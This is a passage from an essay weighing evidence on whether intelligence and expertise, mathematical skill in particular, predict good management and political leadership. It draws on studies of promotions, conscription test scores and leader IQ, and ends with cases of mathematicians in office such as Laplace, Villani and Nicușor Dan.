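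Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on when to trust it. The environment has to be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had a long time to learn its regularities from feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters can meet both conditions. Long-range political forecasters usually can't, which fits what Philip Tetlock found when he scored experts' predictions.

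Mathematics is close to the kind end of the scale. A student can often find a mistake in a proof the same afternoon, and a program such as Lean can reject a faulty step within seconds. Feedback on the choice of a research problem is slower, since a mathematician may work for ten years before she learns whether she chose well. But even then, a growing economy won't make a flawed proof look correct, as it can make a bad policy look successful.

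Politics is close to the wicked end because elections produce a clear result on a known date, but their results are weak evidence of which decisions were good. Suppose a finance minister's policy raises economic growth by half a percentage point a year, while other factors typically move growth up or down by two points. After one year, the minister can't tell whether the policy worked. The minister would need about 64 years of data for the benefit to be twice the statistical uncertainty in average growth.

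People also react to a leader in ways that hide his mistakes. A minister who shouts at officials when they bring bad news will soon hear less of it, and may conclude that things are going well. A manager who thinks an employee is useless may give him only dull work, then see the employee's boredom as proof that he was right.

Some political work does give quick, accurate feedback. A party whip, who gets members of parliament to vote with their party, predicts in the morning how each member will vote and finds out that evening. A newcomer could learn this part of politics fairly quickly. Mathematicians may have more trouble than other newcomers with the rest, because they learned to trust their judgement in a field where they find out when they are wrong. This is a guess, because none of the research on feedback compared mathematicians with other people who enter politics.

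### When firms promote their best sellers

Salespeople get fairly clear feedback, because the customer either buys or doesn't. Their employers also know who sells the most, and often make those people managers. In a satirical 1969 book, Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull described the "Peter Principle", which holds that employees rise until they reach a job they can't do. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested a version of this idea, in which firms promote people who excel at their current job over people who would make better managers. It used records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers in that period.

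The economists judged each manager by how he or she changed other people's sales. Suppose a woman sells $100,000 of software a month under one manager and $110,000 after moving to another. If many people sell more when they join the second manager and less when they leave him, he is probably good at the job. Managers got no credit for inheriting a strong team, because the economists compared each worker with her own record under other managers. Benson and his colleagues also allowed for changes that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a rise in demand.

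Firms strongly favoured their best sellers when promoting. Doubling a worker's sales, relative to colleagues in the same firm, raised the chance of promotion in the next month by 32%. Being the top seller on a team helped even more, adding 0.66 percentage points to an average chance of 0.23%.

But the best sellers did not make the best managers. When a new manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, each of his subordinates sold about 6.1% less. This estimate is uncertain, since it is significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. Among managers who took over a team they had never belonged to, the fall was slightly larger and was significant at the 5% level.

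The comparison could mislead us even if selling and managing were unrelated. Imagine a firm with 100 workers, of whom half are strong sellers and half would be good managers, with no connection between the two. The firm promotes everyone who has at least one of these qualities. That includes 50 strong sellers, half of whom are good managers, and 25 weak sellers, all of whom are good managers. Anyone who studied only the promoted workers would think that selling well makes people worse at managing, but the difference arises because the firm promoted weak sellers only if they would be good managers.

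Benson and colleagues therefore looked at workers who were promoted only because their firm was promoting many people that month. Among these borderline candidates, the strong sellers made worse managers than the weak sellers. So the firms were setting a lower standard for their top sellers, and could have had better managers if they had promoted fewer top sellers. The economists estimated that a policy aimed only at finding good managers would have raised average managerial quality by 30%.

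The firms may still have had good reason to promote their best salespeople. Promotion is also a reward, and salespeople may work less hard if it goes to someone who sells less. Firms that already paid strong commissions had less need of that reward, and they gave less weight to sales when promoting people. So did firms whose managers led large teams, which had more to lose from a bad manager.

The records also showed that past collaboration was a better sign that a worker would manage well. Some workers shared the credit for their sales with many colleagues, while over 40% had worked alone for the past year. Firms did not consistently favour the more collaborative workers. Thorndike and Woodworth might have expected these workers to manage better, because dividing a complicated sale among several colleagues is part of a manager's job.

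### Managers chosen by lottery

Firms choose their managers and don't assign them to teams at random, but an experiment can control both how managers are chosen and which teams they lead. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment with 555 people, most of them graduate students, at the University of Essex. The researchers preregistered it, recording their main plans before collecting the data. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the final version of the paper in 2026.

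Each team had a manager and two workers, who had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical puzzles. Teams gained a point for each correct answer and lost half a point for each wrong one, but a team's final score was the lowest of its scores on the three kinds of puzzle. If a team had 20 points for numerical puzzles, 18 for spatial and 6 for analytical, its final score was 6, and solving more numerical puzzles would not raise it.

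The manager decided who worked on what and could change the assignments at any time. She could see how well her workers had done on each kind of puzzle in earlier tests. Her screen showed the team's score but not which kind of puzzle was holding it back, so she had to ask. She also solved puzzles, and some managers became so absorbed in them that they forgot about the team. The workers earned the same amount however well they did, so the manager had to motivate them without money.

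To separate managing from puzzle-solving, Weidmann and colleagues used everyone's earlier solo scores to predict how well each team would do:

team score = (*a* × manager's solo skill) + (*b* × workers' solo skill) + remainder

The remainder is the part of a team's result that its members' skill at puzzles does not explain. Each manager led four different, randomly chosen teams, and her contribution was the average of the four remainders. Suppose a manager's teams were predicted to score 10, 12, 9 and 11 but scored 12, 13, 11 and 12. The remainders are 2, 1, 2 and 1, so her contribution is 1.5 points. One good result might come from a lucky combination of people, but a manager whose teams repeatedly beat the prediction is probably improving their performance.

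Over eight minutes, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised her team's score by 0.22 standard deviations. When the researchers also counted her own skill at the puzzles, the figure rose to 0.28, about the same as the gain from workers who were one standard deviation better at puzzles.

The better managers more often started each person on the right kind of puzzle, and they got more work out of people. They were also less likely to leave someone working on puzzles that could no longer help. This happened at the end of the task in 13% of all teams, but in only about 7% of teams whose managers were one standard deviation above average. A manager's own skill at a kind of puzzle did not make her workers solve it faster. But a manager can teach little in eight minutes, so knowing the work may matter more in jobs that take years to learn.

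Among managers chosen by lottery, two tests predicted who would do well. One measured "economic decision-making", the ability to use limited resources sensibly. People taking it had to work out which task each worker should do, even when one worker was better than another at everything. The other measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Their correlations with managers' contributions were 0.23 and 0.22. Age, sex, work experience, personality and the ability to read emotions from photographs of people's eyes had no clear effect.

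These correlations are modest, but four teams give only a rough measure of each manager, which makes any correlation look weaker. The decision-making test's success is unsurprising, because people taking it assign workers to tasks, which was much of what the managers had to do. This looks more like the shared elements that Thorndike and Woodworth had described than like far transfer.

*How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, also reported that tests of fluid intelligence and economic decision-making both predicted performance. The 2026 abstract mentions only economic decision-making. Both versions report the same laboratory experiment, so their agreement about fluid intelligence is not independent confirmation.

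### People who want to be in charge

Before they knew their roles, all participants rated how much they wanted to manage, from 1 to 10. In about half the sessions, the keenest people became managers, and in the others, managers were chosen by lottery. Extraverts and people who liked taking risks were especially keen to manage.

*How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that managers who selected themselves performed worse than managers chosen at random. In the 2025 draft, the self-selected managers' teams scored about 0.13 standard deviations lower, but the evidence was weak. A difference at least this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time if the two groups were really equal. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the teams' intelligence and skill at puzzles, the gap was about 0.1 and even less certain.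 A safer conclusion is that people who wanted the job were no better at it, and may have been slightly worse.

Overconfidence is a possible explanation, because a manager who is sure she understands people may not bother to ask her team which puzzles are holding them back. People who wanted to manage overrated their performance more than others did. Among the self-selected managers, those who thought they were best with people tended to do worse on the test of reading emotions. Higher scores on a shortened version of Ferris and colleagues' political skill questionnaire also went with worse management in this group, but had almost no connection with performance among managers chosen by lottery.

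The researchers found this explanation while exploring the data, so it still needs to be tested in a new experiment. But the result is relevant to politics, where nearly everyone who holds office first had to want it. If wanting power is a poor sign of skill, some people who would govern well, including some mathematicians, never stand for election.

### From the laboratory to the shop floor

People in the experiment managed strangers for eight minutes, so nobody had to fire a friend, keep a promise made a year earlier or settle a quarrel between two people who would have to keep working together. The researchers looked for signs that their measure worked outside the laboratory, but they had not included these checks in their registered plan.

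The researchers found career histories on LinkedIn for 73 of the managers in the experiment. Those who had contributed one standard deviation more had received 0.16 more promotions a year, where the average was 0.25. This shows that the experiment measured something employers value, but not that the participants were good managers at work, because firms also promote people for other reasons, as the sales study found.

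The other check was closer to real management. It used data from a South American grocery chain that moves managers between its stores. The researchers estimated each manager's effect on sales, much as Benson and colleagues had. When a manager one standard deviation above average arrived at a store, sales rose by about 25%, or $4.1 million a year. That figure may be too high, because the researchers used store sales both to identify the better managers and to measure their effect, so they may have mistaken some good luck for good management.

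The same decision-making test again predicted performance in a sample of 94 store managers. Those who scored one standard deviation higher performed about 0.19 standard deviations better. Fluid intelligence did not predict performance. The chain may have already rejected people who were not clever enough for the job, leaving managers whose intelligence varied too little to predict how well they did. With so few managers, the result could also be due to chance.

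Weidmann and colleagues estimate that firms could gain a lot by choosing managers with this test. In the laboratory, people in the top third on it were 0.7 standard deviations better as managers than those who had put themselves forward, and they also did better than the people who had been best at the puzzles. But that top third had only about 30 people, and the researchers made this comparison after seeing which test worked best. That tends to exaggerate the benefit, so a firm that adopted the test would probably gain less.

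### When experts do lead well

Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, has collected evidence that seems to show that skill in a field does carry over to managing people. In 2011, she compared leading American hospitals in fields such as cancer and heart surgery. Those with a doctor as chief executive had quality scores about 25% higher than those run by professional managers. She had earlier found that British research universities improved more when their leaders had been distinguished scholars. With Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, she found that professional basketball teams won more games under coaches who had been outstanding players.

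A manager who is an expert in the field can see things that an outsider misses. When a surgeon complains that a new schedule is dangerous, a chief executive who has operated on patients can better judge whether it is dangerous or just inconvenient. She knows which results depend on skill and which on luck, and she may find it easier to recruit good surgeons because they respect her. Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Oswald reported in 2017 that workers were much more satisfied with their jobs when their bosses were competent, including bosses who could do the workers' jobs themselves.

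These studies did not assign leaders to organisations at random. An excellent hospital may find it easier to persuade a famous doctor to run it, so the quality may have come first. The evidence from universities is somewhat better, because Goodall looked at how they performed after the leader arrived. But a university that was about to improve might still have attracted a better scholar.

The hospital and sales studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Goodall compared doctors with people who had never practised medicine. Benson and colleagues followed people who already knew how to sell, so their study could measure only the value of being better than other sellers. Knowing the work may help a manager a great deal up to a certain point and much less beyond it. For example, a head of surgery who has never operated is at a serious disadvantage, but the best surgeon in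 the country may be no better at judging a schedule than a good surgeon is.

The basketball study is harder to reconcile with this, because former stars did better as coaches than former ordinary players did. Players may listen to someone they grew up admiring, or stars may coach well because working out how to beat an opponent is a large part of both jobs. Teams can also choose from many retired stars and hire only those who seem able to coach. So being the best at the work isn't always a bad sign, and how much it helps depends on how much of that work the manager still does.

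Promoting the best practitioner is usually a poor way to choose a manager from people who all know the work. Suppose a firm has thirty competent engineers whose engineering skill is unrelated to their managerial skill. If the firm promotes the best engineer, it should expect an average manager. If it could measure managerial skill perfectly, it could choose someone about two standard deviations above the group's average. Even with a test that had only a 0.5 correlation with managerial skill, it could expect to choose someone about one standard deviation above average. The firm would lose far more by ignoring the test than by passing over its best engineer, as long as all the candidates knew enough engineering.

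On this evidence, a good mathematician may be well suited to run a mathematics institute, where she can tell a promising idea from a hopeless one. A government, by contrast, runs courts, armies and hospitals, and its leaders have to bargain with people who want incompatible things. Nobody is an expert in all of that, but someone who has spent years in a ministry or a parliament has practised more of it than a mathematician has. Aristotle made a similar point about experience.

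## How clever are leaders, and what does that show?

Swedish army test scores make it possible to check Dwarkesh Patel's guess about power and abstract reasoning. The army tested about 90% of men born between 1951 and 1980 before military service, mostly at 18. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked their results to their later careers.

### The Swedish scores

The army's written test covered verbal, numerical, spatial and technical problems. Scores ran from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so one point equals roughly 7.5 IQ points. A psychologist also interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and gave them a second score from 1 to 9 for leadership potential. The interview manual is secret, but the score reflects traits such as social maturity, perseverance, initiative and calm under stress. Better results led to better postings,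 so the men had good reason to try.

These were the average scores in 2011, with the cognitive scores also converted to IQ:

| Men working as | Cognitive score | Approximate IQ | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 107 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 111 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives (10–24 employees) | 5.8 | 106 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives (25–249 employees) | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 |
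| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 113 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 114 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 115 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 118 | 6.5 |

The politicians scored well above average but below the doctors. The average mayor's cognitive score was higher than those of about 73% of men, and the average doctor's was higher than those of about 88%.

Politicians' scores also rose with their rank. In elections from 1991 to 2010, the average cognitive score was 5.6 for candidates who failed to win a council seat, 6.0 for councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Some economic theories had predicted the opposite, because able people usually have to give up better-paid work to enter politics.

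Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings to test whether rich families simply produce sons who do well on tests and also have the connections to enter politics. The councillors scored higher than their siblings, and the gap was about 70% as large as the gap between councillors and the whole population. Their fathers had also earned about as much as other men. So something about the individuals seems to have helped them into office, and intelligence may have been part of it.

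The doctors' higher scores don't prove that medicine requires more intelligence than running a town. Medical schools select students largely on their academic results, while parties don't require candidates for mayor to take an exam. The doctors also did about as well as the mayors on the leadership score, so neither test explains why more doctors don't become mayors. Many of them probably prefer medicine. Similarly, Science Norway reports that the economist Samuli Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest many of the cleverest people may think the pressure and uncertainty of being a chief executive are not worth the money.

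Dal Bó and colleagues describe academics as smart but lacking in leadership. This is a little unfair to the economists, whose average leadership score of 5.9 was above the 5.3 for all men with a score. But the economists scored lower on average than mayors or chief executives of even the smallest firms in the table, which suggests that those jobs attract or select people for something besides intelligence.

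Knüpfer's own study of chief executives, *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2016), supports this. It used Swedish data on cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height at 18. According to Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful*, the median head of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for the three traits combined. Chief executives differed from people in other skilled professions most in noncognitive ability. Still, one man in twenty has a combination that good, and hardly any of them run large companies. The economists concluded that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but are not enough.

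The Swedish politicians' scores cover only men, although women held about a quarter of the mayors' posts. Swedish parties rank their candidates, and voters rarely change the order, so the scores may reflect parties' choices more than voters'. Because the scores only describe who got into office, they also don't show whether cleverer politicians govern better.

### Do cleverer leaders do better?

To find out how much intelligence helps, researchers have to compare leaders who do well with leaders who do badly. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples from earlier research and found an average correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. Some of this research covered who emerges as a leader, and some how effective leaders are. Adjusting for the narrow range of intelligence in such samples raised the correlation to 0.27. At that modest correlation,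 intelligence would statistically account for about 7% of the variation in leadership.

Other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence were more strongly correlated with leadership than test scores were. This may be because seeming clever helps a leader more than being clever does, or because people assume that leaders they admire are intelligent.

Judge and colleagues found that intelligence correlated about as strongly with objective measures of leadership as with people's ratings of leaders. Weidmann and colleagues found a similar correlation for fluid intelligence in a laboratory experiment that measured what teams produced. So the benefit of intelligence does not seem to be limited to how people rate leaders.

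### Can a leader be too clever?

A modest average correlation could hide a point beyond which extra intelligence makes a leader less effective. In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton predicted such a point for leaders whose influence depends on how others see them. His theory assumes that people accept a leader cleverer than they are, but only if they can follow what the leader says. He put the limit at a gap of about one standard deviation in intelligence. He also assumed that anyone cleverer than the leader is a possible critic.

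Let *F*(*x*) be the share of a group who are less than *x* standard deviations above its average intelligence. A leader at *x* then has net support of:

support = [*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* − 1)] − [1 − *F*(*x*)]

The first bracket is the share of people who are less clever than the leader but close enough to understand him, and the second is the share who are cleverer. If intelligence follows a bell curve, support is greatest when *x* is ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. About 31% of the group then understand the leader and look up to him, while 12% are possible critics. A leader three standard deviations above the average has almost no critics, but only 2% of the group are close enough to understand him.

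On this theory, the best level of intelligence for a leader depends on how intelligent the followers are. The ideal leader would have an IQ of about 118 in a group that averaged 100, but about 148 in a group that averaged 130. A brilliant mathematician might therefore lead other mathematicians well but almost everyone else poorly.

The theory's weakest assumption is that clever leaders cannot explain themselves more clearly. Simonton thought that a leader who simplified a message would seem condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others. That must happen sometimes, but good teachers regularly explain difficult ideas without losing the respect of their students or their colleagues.

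Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the prediction on 379 managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. On average, nearly eight people rated each manager's leadership. Most were subordinates, but some were colleagues and bosses. The researchers also had scores from a 12-minute intelligence test for 171 of the managers. They guessed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected managers with an IQ of about 124 to get the best ratings. The ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120 and fell above that.

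The evidence that ratings rise with IQ is better than the evidence that they fall past the peak. The 171 managers had an average IQ of about 111. If their scores followed a bell curve, only about 38 were above the peak, and only about ten had an IQ above 130. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which has to come down after its peak, so the curve might have looked much the same if the ratings had merely levelled off. They had also expected the cleverest managers to get worse marks for bad habits, such as failing to act when their staff needed them, but they found no clear effect.

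Ratings also differ from results, since a manager might confuse her staff and still choose the product that saves the company. Antonakis and colleagues warn that their findings do not show that high intelligence is useless to leaders. They expect the peak to be much higher for chief executives, whose work depends more on strategy. They also cite a correlation of 0.55 between the estimated intelligence of American presidents and historians' ratings of their performance. But most of those presidents never took an IQ test, so the estimates are judgements, and anyone who thinks a president was great may also be inclined to think he was clever.

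For a politician, though, being rated well is part of succeeding, because an election is a kind of rating. Antonakis and colleagues note that the brightest presidents tended to win by the narrowest margins. If that is right, intelligence may help a president use power well but make it slightly harder to get elected.

### Should leaders come from the top 0.1%?

Barak and Edelman draw a stronger conclusion from the Swedish scores, which they take as support for their view of long-range decisions. They accept that intelligence is more than IQ, but they think a machine's main advantage over people would be processing a lot of information quickly, which IQ roughly measures in humans. If this skill were the key to leading companies or countries, they argue, we would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average, but Swedish leaders score far lower.

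Companies might be making a mistake by not hiring cleverer chief executives. Barak and Edelman find this implausible, because companies already pay chief executives so much that they should be able to attract cleverer people if it were worth it.

Paul Christiano thought this was the weakest part of their essay. He pointed out that competent chief executives are quite clever, if not geniuses, and gave several reasons why the cleverest people would rarely be in charge even if intelligence mattered a great deal.

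People have many mental abilities, which are only modestly correlated, so the people who are best at one are rarely the best at another. The Swedish army's written test and interview scores, for example, have a correlation of 0.34. If that correlation held at the extremes, men who scored three standard deviations above average on the written test would average only about one standard deviation above the mean in the interview.

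Christiano also thought that chief executives rely on a huge amount of experience. A steel company that wants someone with twenty years in the industry may have only a few dozen serious candidates, so it is very unlikely that any of them is among the cleverest people in the country.

Finally, companies don't always choose the best person, as with the American firms that promoted their top salespeople. Christiano also objected to generalizing from chief executives to all planning. Even if intelligence did little for people who run companies, it might do more for someone planning a long research project.

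The two sides disagree about what chief executives' pay shows. Christiano thought that their high pay, unusual intelligence and ability to move between companies were some evidence that their mental ability makes a large difference to how firms perform. Barak and Edelman doubt that talent for leadership moves so easily, and mention that Steve Jobs was far more successful at Apple than at NeXT, another computer company he led. The Swedish pay data don't strongly support either side. In an earlier version of their study, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014) found that heads of large companies were in the top 0.2% for pay, but that the three traits explained less than a quarter of chief executives' extra pay.

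### What a modest correlation predicts

Christiano gave no figures, but we can repeat the rough bell-curve calculation for leaders, replacing the assumed correlation of 0.5 with the 0.27 that Judge and colleagues found. This assumes that extra intelligence improves leadership, on average, at every level.

A one-in-a-million leader is 4.75 standard deviations above average in leadership. Given the correlation of 0.27, their expected intelligence is 0.27 × 4.75, or about 1.28 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 119. Some would be much cleverer, because individuals vary around the expected figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.27²), or 0.96. About 3% of these leaders would be in the top 0.1% for intelligence, which is 30 times the share in the general population, but the other 97% would fall below that level.

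A genius with an IQ of 160, four standard deviations above average, has an expected leadership score of 0.27 × 4, or 1.08 standard deviations above average. A one-in-a-thousand leader is 3.09 standard deviations above average. The genius has about a 1.8% chance of being that good, which is 18 times the ordinary chance but still small.

People with an IQ of 160 or more are also rare, at about one in 32,000, so even with their advantage they would make up fewer than one in a thousand of these leaders. We should therefore expect rulers to have moderately high IQs even if more intelligence always helps.

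The correlation would have to be at least 3.09 ÷ 4.75, or 0.65, for the average one-in-a-million leader to be in the top 0.1% for intelligence, as Barak and Edelman expected. The Swedish scores are therefore good evidence against the view that leadership consists mostly of intelligence, but poor evidence that a leader would gain nothing from more of it.

Swedish mayors are less clever than this calculation predicts. Sweden has about seven million adults and 290 municipalities, so about one adult in 24,000 is a mayor. If mayors were the best leaders in the country, they would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average in leadership, and their expected IQ would be about 116. Their actual average is 109, which fits a correlation of only about 0.15 between intelligence and becoming a mayor.

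Imperfect selection could explain the difference, since many good leaders never run for office and some mayors are probably bad leaders. If intelligence correlates at 0.27 with leading well, and leading well correlates at 0.55 with becoming a mayor, then intelligence would correlate at about 0.15 with becoming a mayor if it helped only by making people better leaders.

The right correlation is uncertain, and some of the results depend heavily on it. Antonakis and colleagues quote a lower figure from the same meta-analysis, a correlation of 0.17 between test scores and ratings of leaders. The correlation for American presidents was much higher.

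| Correlation | Expected IQ of a one-in-a-million leader | Chance that this leader is in the top 0.1% for intelligence | Chance that someone with an IQ of 160 is a one-in-a-thousand leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 112 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.27 | 119 | 3% | 1.8% |
| 0.55 | 139 | 28% | 14% |

Even with the highest correlation, most of the best leaders would not be in the top 0.1% for intelligence, and six out of seven people with an IQ of 160 would not be one-in-a-thousand leaders. The calculation is less reliable at these extremes, because most leadership research has studied ordinary managers and students. If there is a peak, and it applies to results as well as ratings, the cleverest people would do worse than the table suggests.

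We cannot reliably predict from these figures how well a machine far more intelligent than any human would lead. Suppose we could place a machine on the same scale, 20 standard deviations above the human average. If the correlation of 0.27 still held, its expected leadership would be 5.4 standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 30 million reaches. But if the parabola that Antonakis and colleagues fitted continued that far, the machine would get worse ratings than any manager in their study. No human is that intelligent, so we cannot use data from people to test which prediction is right. Simonton's explanation for the peak might apply to a machine too, since people may refuse to follow a leader they cannot understand. A machine might avoid this problem if it could explain its plans to each person in terms that person understood.

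## What happened when mathematicians took office

A few people with exceptional mathematical training have held political office. Intelligence correlates only modestly with leadership, so we should expect such people to do somewhat better than average in office, with wide variation. Of the five men discussed below, Pierre-Simon Laplace and Cédric Villani were among the best researchers of their generations, Lee Hsien Loong and Nicușor Dan were brilliant students, and Antanas Mockus was mainly a teacher.

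### Laplace: six weeks as a minister

Laplace worked out how the planets disturb one another's orbits and did much to create the modern theory of probability. In 1785 he examined and passed a sixteen-year-old artillery cadet named Napoleon Bonaparte. Napoleon seized power in November 1799. Within days he made Laplace minister of the interior, in charge of local government, schools, hospitals and public works, but replaced him six weeks later.

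In exile on Saint Helena, Napoleon called Laplace a worse-than-mediocre administrator who looked for subtleties everywhere and brought "the spirit of the infinitely small" into government. People have quoted this ever since, but Napoleon had reasons to be unfair. He had replaced Laplace as minister with his brother Lucien, who had helped him carry out the coup, and the appointment looked better if Laplace had been hopeless. Laplace had also accepted years of honours from Napoleon, including the chancellorship of the Senate, and then voted to depose him in 1814.

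The historian of mathematics Ivor Grattan-Guinness thought Napoleon had only wanted Laplace as a placeholder while consolidating his own power. Laplace's six weeks in office were short, but ministers changed often in those years. France changed its interior minister twelve times between August 1790 and April 1794, more than once every four months on average. During Laplace's term, the government fixed the legal length of the metre, a project he had worked on for years, but he had no time to reform the schools or the hospitals.

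Laplace got the post through Napoleon's favour and lost it when Napoleon preferred someone else. Napoleon may still have been right about him, since Laplace had never run anything like a ministry. But six weeks in office is too short to tell, and a newcomer who knew no mathematics might have done no better.

### Lee Hsien Loong: twenty years of preparation

Lee came first in mathematics at Cambridge in 1973. The mathematician Béla Bollobás, who taught him there, later said that Lee was far ahead of the next student and could have become a world-class researcher. Lee decided against it, writing to his tutor that he belonged in Singapore and that a mathematician has little say in what goes on around him.

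Unlike most mathematicians, Lee Hsien Loong had an obvious alternative to a career in mathematics. His father, Lee Kuan Yew, was Singapore's first prime minister, and his father's People's Action Party has governed since 1959. The younger Lee became a brigadier-general in the army and entered parliament in 1984. He then spent about twenty years in government, including as trade minister, finance minister and head of the central bank, before becoming prime minister in 2004, at the age of 52. His path from mathematics through the army and lesser posts to power in his early fifties closely resembled Plato's plan for training rulers.

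He won office mostly because of his family and party. The party's leaders had chosen him before he led it into an election. Mathematics may have helped indirectly, because the party recruits heavily among people with outstanding academic records.

Lee governed Singapore for almost twenty years. Income per person rose from about $27,000 to about $85,000, although inflation and a stronger currency account for part of the increase. In 2011, after complaints about housing costs, crowded trains and immigration, Lee apologised during the election campaign for the government's mistakes. His party's share of the vote fell to 60%, its lowest since independence, but it still won 81 of the 87 seats. Critics say the electoral rules and the defamation suits that Singapore's leaders have brought against opponents make the party very hard to beat. His long tenure is therefore weaker evidence of political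 skill than it would be in a country where governments often lose.

Before Lee Hsien Loong took office, Singapore had grown rich quickly under Lee Kuan Yew, a lawyer, and Goh Chok Tong, who had studied economics. Its prosperity under all three prime ministers probably owed more to its civil service and institutions than to what they had studied at university. Lee Hsien Loong's record does count against Isaiah Berlin's suggestion that scientific training makes people worse at politics, at least for someone who also has decades of practice in government.

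### Antanas Mockus: mimes and murder rates

Mockus studied mathematics in France and philosophy in Colombia, and taught at the National University in Bogotá, but he is not known for mathematical research. He became the university's rector, and in 1993 drew wide attention by dropping his trousers in front of a hall of jeering students. He resigned, ran for mayor of Bogotá the next year without the backing of a traditional party, and won about 64% of the vote. Many voters were tired of the established parties, and he was clearly different from ordinary politicians.

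As mayor from 1995 to 1997 and again from 2001 to 2003, Mockus tried to make people answer to one another as well as to the police. He hired mimes to mock drivers who blocked pedestrian crossings. He gave motorists thumbs-up and thumbs-down cards to praise or shame each other. He had workers paint stars on the road where pedestrians had died. He also made bars close at one in the morning and restricted the carrying of guns.

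Road deaths fell from about 1,300 a year in the mid-1990s to about 600 by the end of his second term. The homicide rate fell 71%, from 80 per 100,000 people in 1993 to about 23 in 2003. Colombia's rate fell by only about a third over roughly the same period, so the national trend doesn't fully explain Bogotá's improvement.

People disagree about how much of this was due to Mockus. Homicides had begun to fall before he took office and kept falling under Enrique Peñalosa, the mayor between his two terms, who rebuilt the city's pavements and parks and started a rapid bus network. The national police had also begun a major reform in 1993. The economist Fabio Sánchez and his colleagues concluded in 2003 that more effective policing explained much more of the fall in homicides than early closing or disarmament did.

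The gun restrictions are the easiest of his policies to test, because they applied only at certain times, such as weekends after payday and public holidays. In 2000, Andrés Villaveces and colleagues reported that Bogotá's homicide rate was about 13% lower while the ban was in force than at similar times when people could carry guns. That is a large benefit for one simple rule, though it accounts for only a small part of the 71% fall. The mimes are harder to assess because the city changed its traffic policing at about the same time.

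Mathematics seems to have contributed little to Mockus's work as mayor. He explained his policies with ideas from philosophy and social science about how law, conscience and custom shape behaviour, and running a large, quarrelsome university was probably better practice for running a city than mathematics was. He also won office only in Bogotá. In 2010 he reached the presidential runoff but won less than 30% of the vote against Juan Manuel Santos, who had the support of a large party and the popular outgoing president.

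### Cédric Villani: with a party and without one

Villani won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2010 for his work on how gases and plasmas settle into equilibrium. He became a celebrity in France and ran a leading mathematical institute in Paris. In 2017 Emmanuel Macron's new party chose him to run for parliament in a district south of Paris that includes the university campus at Orsay. He won about 69% of the vote in the second round.

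Villani's fame probably helped him win, but his party took 308 of the 577 seats that year, many with candidates who had never held office. In parliament, he was most influential as an expert. He co-wrote a report on improving mathematics teaching, and another of his reports helped shape a national AI strategy for which Macron promised €1.5 billion. This work used his scientific knowledge, while other people made the political decisions.

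His attempt to lead went badly. When the party chose Benjamin Griveaux as its candidate for mayor of Paris in 2019, Villani ran anyway. Macron asked him to give way, he refused, and the party expelled him. When Griveaux withdrew over a leaked sexual video, the party replaced him with its health minister, Agnès Buzyn, rather than Villani. In the first round in 2020, Buzyn won about 18% of the vote and Villani about 8%. Their combined share was still below the 29% won by the sitting mayor, Anne Hidalgo.

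Party backing best explains most of this. Villani was as good a mathematician in 2020 as in 2017, but he no longer had a popular president's organisation behind him. He also seems to have overestimated how many voters and colleagues would follow him out of the party, which is a failure of political skill. Chance also mattered in 2022, when he defended his seat as the candidate of a left-wing alliance and lost by 19 votes.

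### Nicușor Dan: a president without a majority

Dan won gold medals with perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 1987 and 1988. He earned a doctorate in Paris, returned to Romania in 1998 and worked at the Romanian Academy's mathematics institute. He entered public life by campaigning against the demolition of historic houses and the loss of parks in Bucharest. An association he founded in 2006 won 23 court cases against the city's authorities.

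Nicușor Dan became mayor of Bucharest on his third attempt. In 2012, when one newspaper editor thought him too serious to appeal to the masses, he won 8% of the vote. He won 31% in 2016 and 43% in 2020. His mathematical ability can't explain the improvement, because he had it all along. By 2020 he was well known, had spent four years in parliament and had the support of two large parties. He had also founded a party, which became the third largest in the country, and had left it within a year. A narrow majority of its members had voted to oppose a proposed constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, while he wanted the party to stay out of the matter.

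As mayor, Dan shared power with six district mayors, who issue building permits and control much of the money. In October 2024 one of them sent workers into a central square without the permits Dan said they needed. Dan went there to stop them and came back with documents showing that the city owned the square. The district mayor gave way after the prime minister intervened. Voters had re-elected Dan that June with 48%, more than twice the runner-up's share, though the governing parties had split their vote between rival candidates.

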